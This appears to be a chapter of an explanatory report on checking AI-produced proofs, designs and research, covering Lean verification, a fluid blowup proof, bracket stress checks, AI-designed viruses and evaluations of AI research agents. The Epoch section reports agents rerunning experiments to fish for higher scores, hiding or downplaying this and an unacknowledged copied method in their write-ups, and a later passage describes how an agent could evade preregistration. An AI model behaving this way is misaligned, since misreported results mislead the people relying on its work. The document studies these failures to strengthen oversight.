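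By that standard, even the best model in the comparison failed about half the time, so a company that merged the model's changes without reading them would accept many that a maintainer would have rejected. A higher score would still not be enough for an aircraft, because a maintainer can judge whether a change is sensible and well made but is unlikely to notice a fault that appears once in a million hours.

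## Checking AI-produced designs and research from the result

AI-produced work varies in how much of it a checker can see. Someone checking a program can at least examine the whole program, and a mathematical proof contains every step of its argument. An engineering drawing contains the whole design, but not the conditions the part will meet in use. A research paper describes experiments that its readers did not watch, and it may leave out the ones that failed.

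### What Lean checks in a proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program at its core, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from earlier steps, definitions, or a few axioms that most mathematicians accept. The check gives the same result whether a professor or an AI agent wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it. Anyone can repeat the check, and using a second checker written by other people guards against a bug in the first.

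People still have to check what the proof assumes. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof with the word "sorry", or add a new axiom that assumes the difficult part. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so this check takes seconds. Checking the theorem itself takes longer, because someone has to read the statement and every definition it uses, and decide whether it means what mathematicians intended.

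Small conventions can change the meaning of a formal statement. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Suppose an agent has to prove that a factory's stock, written as deliveries minus sales, never falls below zero. If the statement uses natural numbers, it is true of every factory, including one that has sold more than it received. The proof then meets the specification but not its purpose, like the sorting program that returned an empty list.

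### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. A famous prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

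The words "smooth outside force" need careful checking. The main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = νΔ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and *f* the outside force. Suppose a formal statement required *f* to be smooth only *before* the blowup. A student could then prove the theorem in a few lines. The student picks any swirling flow, multiplies it by 1/(1 − *t*) so that its speed becomes infinite at time 1, puts the result into the equation, and solves for *f*. The flow does blow up, but only because the force becomes infinite too. A proof checker would accept this argument, since it is valid, but the theorem would be worthless.

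A faithful statement must therefore require the force to stay smooth at the moment of blowup and afterwards. An expert can check for this by reading the statement and its definitions, without following the proof. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem accepts a blowup under such a force. Whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force is a separate question. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Someone who reads only the headlines could easily confuse the two theorems.

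Some statements are easier to check. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns where a single function equals zero, so its formal statement is only a few lines long once a library has defined that function.

A finished proof is enough to show that a theorem is true, but not to determine who deserves credit for the proof. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Resolving the dispute would require records of how the proof was produced.

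### Checking a design

An engineer can judge a design without knowing how the designer arrived at it, because the drawing gives the part's shape, dimensions and material. The drawing might not list the loads the part must survive. The engineer should write that list independently of the AI system that produced the design, for the same reason that a coding agent shouldn't write its own tests.

A simple calculation can then catch large mistakes. Suppose an AI system designs a bracket with an arm 100 millimetres long that carries 2,000 newtons at its tip. Where the arm meets the wall, it is 20 millimetres wide and 30 deep. The greatest bending stress there is

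6 × 2,000 × 100 / (20 × 30²) ≈ 67 megapascals

If the system's report gives 7 megapascals, somebody has probably entered a load that is ten times too small.

Real parts often have shapes that no simple formula fits, so engineers simulate them. The software divides the part into small blocks and calculates the stress in each. An engineer should repeat the simulation with smaller blocks, because large blocks can make a dangerous corner look safe. At a perfectly sharp inside corner, the calculated stress keeps rising as the blocks shrink. An AI system that tries thousands of shapes in one coarse simulation will tend to keep those whose stress the simulation underestimates, so the final check should use smaller blocks and preferably different software.

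Calculation and simulation can share a wrong assumption, for example about how firmly the bolts grip. A prototype test can reveal this if the prototype matches the drawing and the test applies the right loads. Finally, a responsible engineer signs the design. Signing gives the engineer a strong reason to insist on the other checks, though it adds no measurement of its own. The engineer needs to know which loads the part must carry and what evidence there is for each, but not why the AI system chose an odd shape.

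### Sixteen working viruses out of about 300

Some designs are so complicated that calculation cannot predict whether they will work. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI models to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They began with a well-studied virus whose genome has about 5,400 letters. After using software to screen out unpromising designs, they tested about 300 of the rest in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

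If a certifier had approved every design that passed the software screen, about 19 approvals in 20 would have been wrong. The laboratory test, which checked whether a virus killed bacteria in a dish, was much more informative, and nobody had to understand how the AI models had composed the genomes. But the test showed only what happened in that dish, so a doctor would need much more evidence before treating an infection with one of these viruses.

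Approving a design also doesn't approve the objects made from it. Even if one of the 16 genomes is a good design, a later batch of the virus could contain copying errors, and a laboratory would have to read the DNA of each batch to find out. The approved drawing of the bracket is like an aircraft's type certificate, and each bracket still needs evidence that it matches the drawing. That evidence will be hard to get if the AI system has put a weld where no ultrasound probe can reach, so the engineer should look for such places before signing.

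This division is less useful if an AI system draws a new bracket for every customer, because no earlier approval covers each new drawing. An authority could instead approve a range of shapes after testing the extremes, much as process qualification covers a range of settings. Any drawing outside the range would need its own review.

### Why a research paper resembles a weld

An empirical study draws a conclusion from observations or experiments. The case for treating such research as a special process, whose result later inspection can't fully verify, has three premises:

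1. Readers can't tell from a paper alone whether its finding is true.
2. How well the results support the finding depends on what the researchers did, including what they discarded.
3. The paper can look the same whether they did it well or badly.

If all three hold, readers need evidence about the process.

The first premise is nearly always true, because a paper reports on something outside itself. Readers can sometimes tell that a paper is wrong. For example, the average of 20 whole-number scores can't be 3.47. But a paper without such errors may still be false, just as a weld without visible cracks may still be weak.

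Arithmetic supports the second premise. Researchers often use a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. If they analyse their data in 20 independent ways, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Discarding all but the best run has a similar effect. If a new way of training an AI model is useless, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still score about 1.5 points above the average.

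The third premise depends on the authors being honest enough to report all ten runs. If they report only the best one, their number looks exactly like the result of a single run.

### Agents that reran their experiments

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human-invented method that neither agent had seen, in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

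On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. This fell to 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for its slower training, and the gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a higher score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol did not mention its reruns. Both also described their methods as more original than they were.

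The human method was probably in the newer models' training data. One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but did not mention it in its write-up. Astra had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation.

This is good evidence for the third premise, though it comes from one task. Epoch's staff could see the reruns because they had the transcripts, but a reader of Sol's write-up had no way to learn about them.

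### Where the comparison with a weld breaks down

Pulling a weld apart to test it destroys that weld, but a scientific finding is usually a general claim that other researchers can test again. Someone who trained a few new models with Fable 5's method would probably have seen that the method did not help, even without the transcripts.

Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which ten are true. They analyse each in 20 independent ways and publish any result that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They will publish about 58 false findings and nearly all of the ten true ones, so about 85 per cent of their findings will be false. Another team then repeats each published study once, on new data, with a single analysis chosen in advance. If that analysis detects 80 per cent of real effects, it will confirm about eight true findings and three false ones, so about 27 per cent of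 the confirmed findings will be false. A second repetition would reduce that to about 2 per cent.

Replication therefore checks results well enough that much research is not a special process in the strict sense. The comparison holds where replication is impossible or too expensive. Nobody can rerun an election, and repeating a 20-year study of diet takes 20 years. Even for a quick experiment, a reader who must decide this week may have only the paper. Replication also does not show where a method came from. It would have confirmed only that Astra's method worked.

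Shared data and code let outsiders repeat the analysis and try others. If a finding disappears when they make an equally reasonable choice, they learn that it depends on the original choice, without having to repeat the experiment. But they can only analyse what the authors kept. A folder with one successful run and correct code will reproduce the published figure even if the authors deleted nine other runs.

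**Preregistration** means filing a plan for the experiment and its analysis with an outside body before collecting the data. It works like a hold point, because it fixes the choices while the results are still unknown. It is hard to evade in a medical trial with hundreds of patients, since nobody can run the trial secretly first. But an AI agent can run a computer experiment 50 times in a night, register the version that worked, and then repeat it as if for the first time. To prevent this, once the agent has registered its plan, someone else should supply new data or choose the random numbers that start each run.

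Discarded work is easier to trace when the researcher is an AI agent, because the system that runs the agent can save every command, while a human scientist's discarded ideas may never be recorded. The company that supplies the computing also records usage for billing. If an agent used 3,000 GPU-hours and the runs in its paper add up to 1,800, a reviewer can ask how the agent used the other 1,200. Some of that time may have gone to legitimate debugging, but the agent should be able to account for it. These records are most useful when the agent can't edit them.

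### Two studies that the original authors rejected

Papers can also have flaws that readers can see. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it expects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and GPUs for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

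They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had given up on their best ideas after small tests. In the study of tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The agent's own automated review had made the same criticism, noting that it had tried only six signals. Over about fifteen rounds, the automated reviews never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

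David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, thought its results were clearly due to "post hoc choices", made after seeing the data. Kirgis and colleagues then read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them, and had supplied a script to reproduce every result. The two judgements are compatible, because a researcher can choose an analysis late without hiding anything. But Africa could only suspect late choices from the paper, and ruling out hidden or misrepresented data required the logs.

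These agents behaved better than the ones in Epoch's test, perhaps because they had no single score to raise. The models were also different, so this is only a guess. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers also had their own answers to the same questions. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

Ordinary conference review hides the authors' names, which avoids some of that bias but lets a developer submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in. If each poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. In two NeurIPS experiments, two separate committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A reader should therefore ask how many papers a developer submitted before treating an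 acceptance as evidence about its AI system.

### Can an AI model judge the research instead?

Expert review takes days, and AI agents can produce papers much faster, so it would help if AI models could do some of the judging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 per cent.

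The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, on about 55 of 92 pairs, compared with the 46 expected by chance. The margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reports that in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. These pairs should be easier than most real decisions, since the test leaves out proposals the researchers found hard to separate.

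In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seem to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might change both results. The labels are also opinions about which project is better, and nobody carried out the projects to check. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The AI agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. That test has a similar limit, because a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

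Models do much better when the problem is fixed and someone can measure success. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had 20 models design experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran them all. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. It is also newer than the models that Epoch and Kirgis et al. tested, so those studies may understate what agents can now do.

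A certifier can use this difference to decide which work to give an AI reviewer. Suppose an agent submits a new training method and claims a three-point gain. A second agent can design a fair comparison and run it on new data, and a person can check the score. Experts still need to judge whether the method was worth studying, and the evidence from *TASTE* suggests they should not let a model's verdict replace their own.
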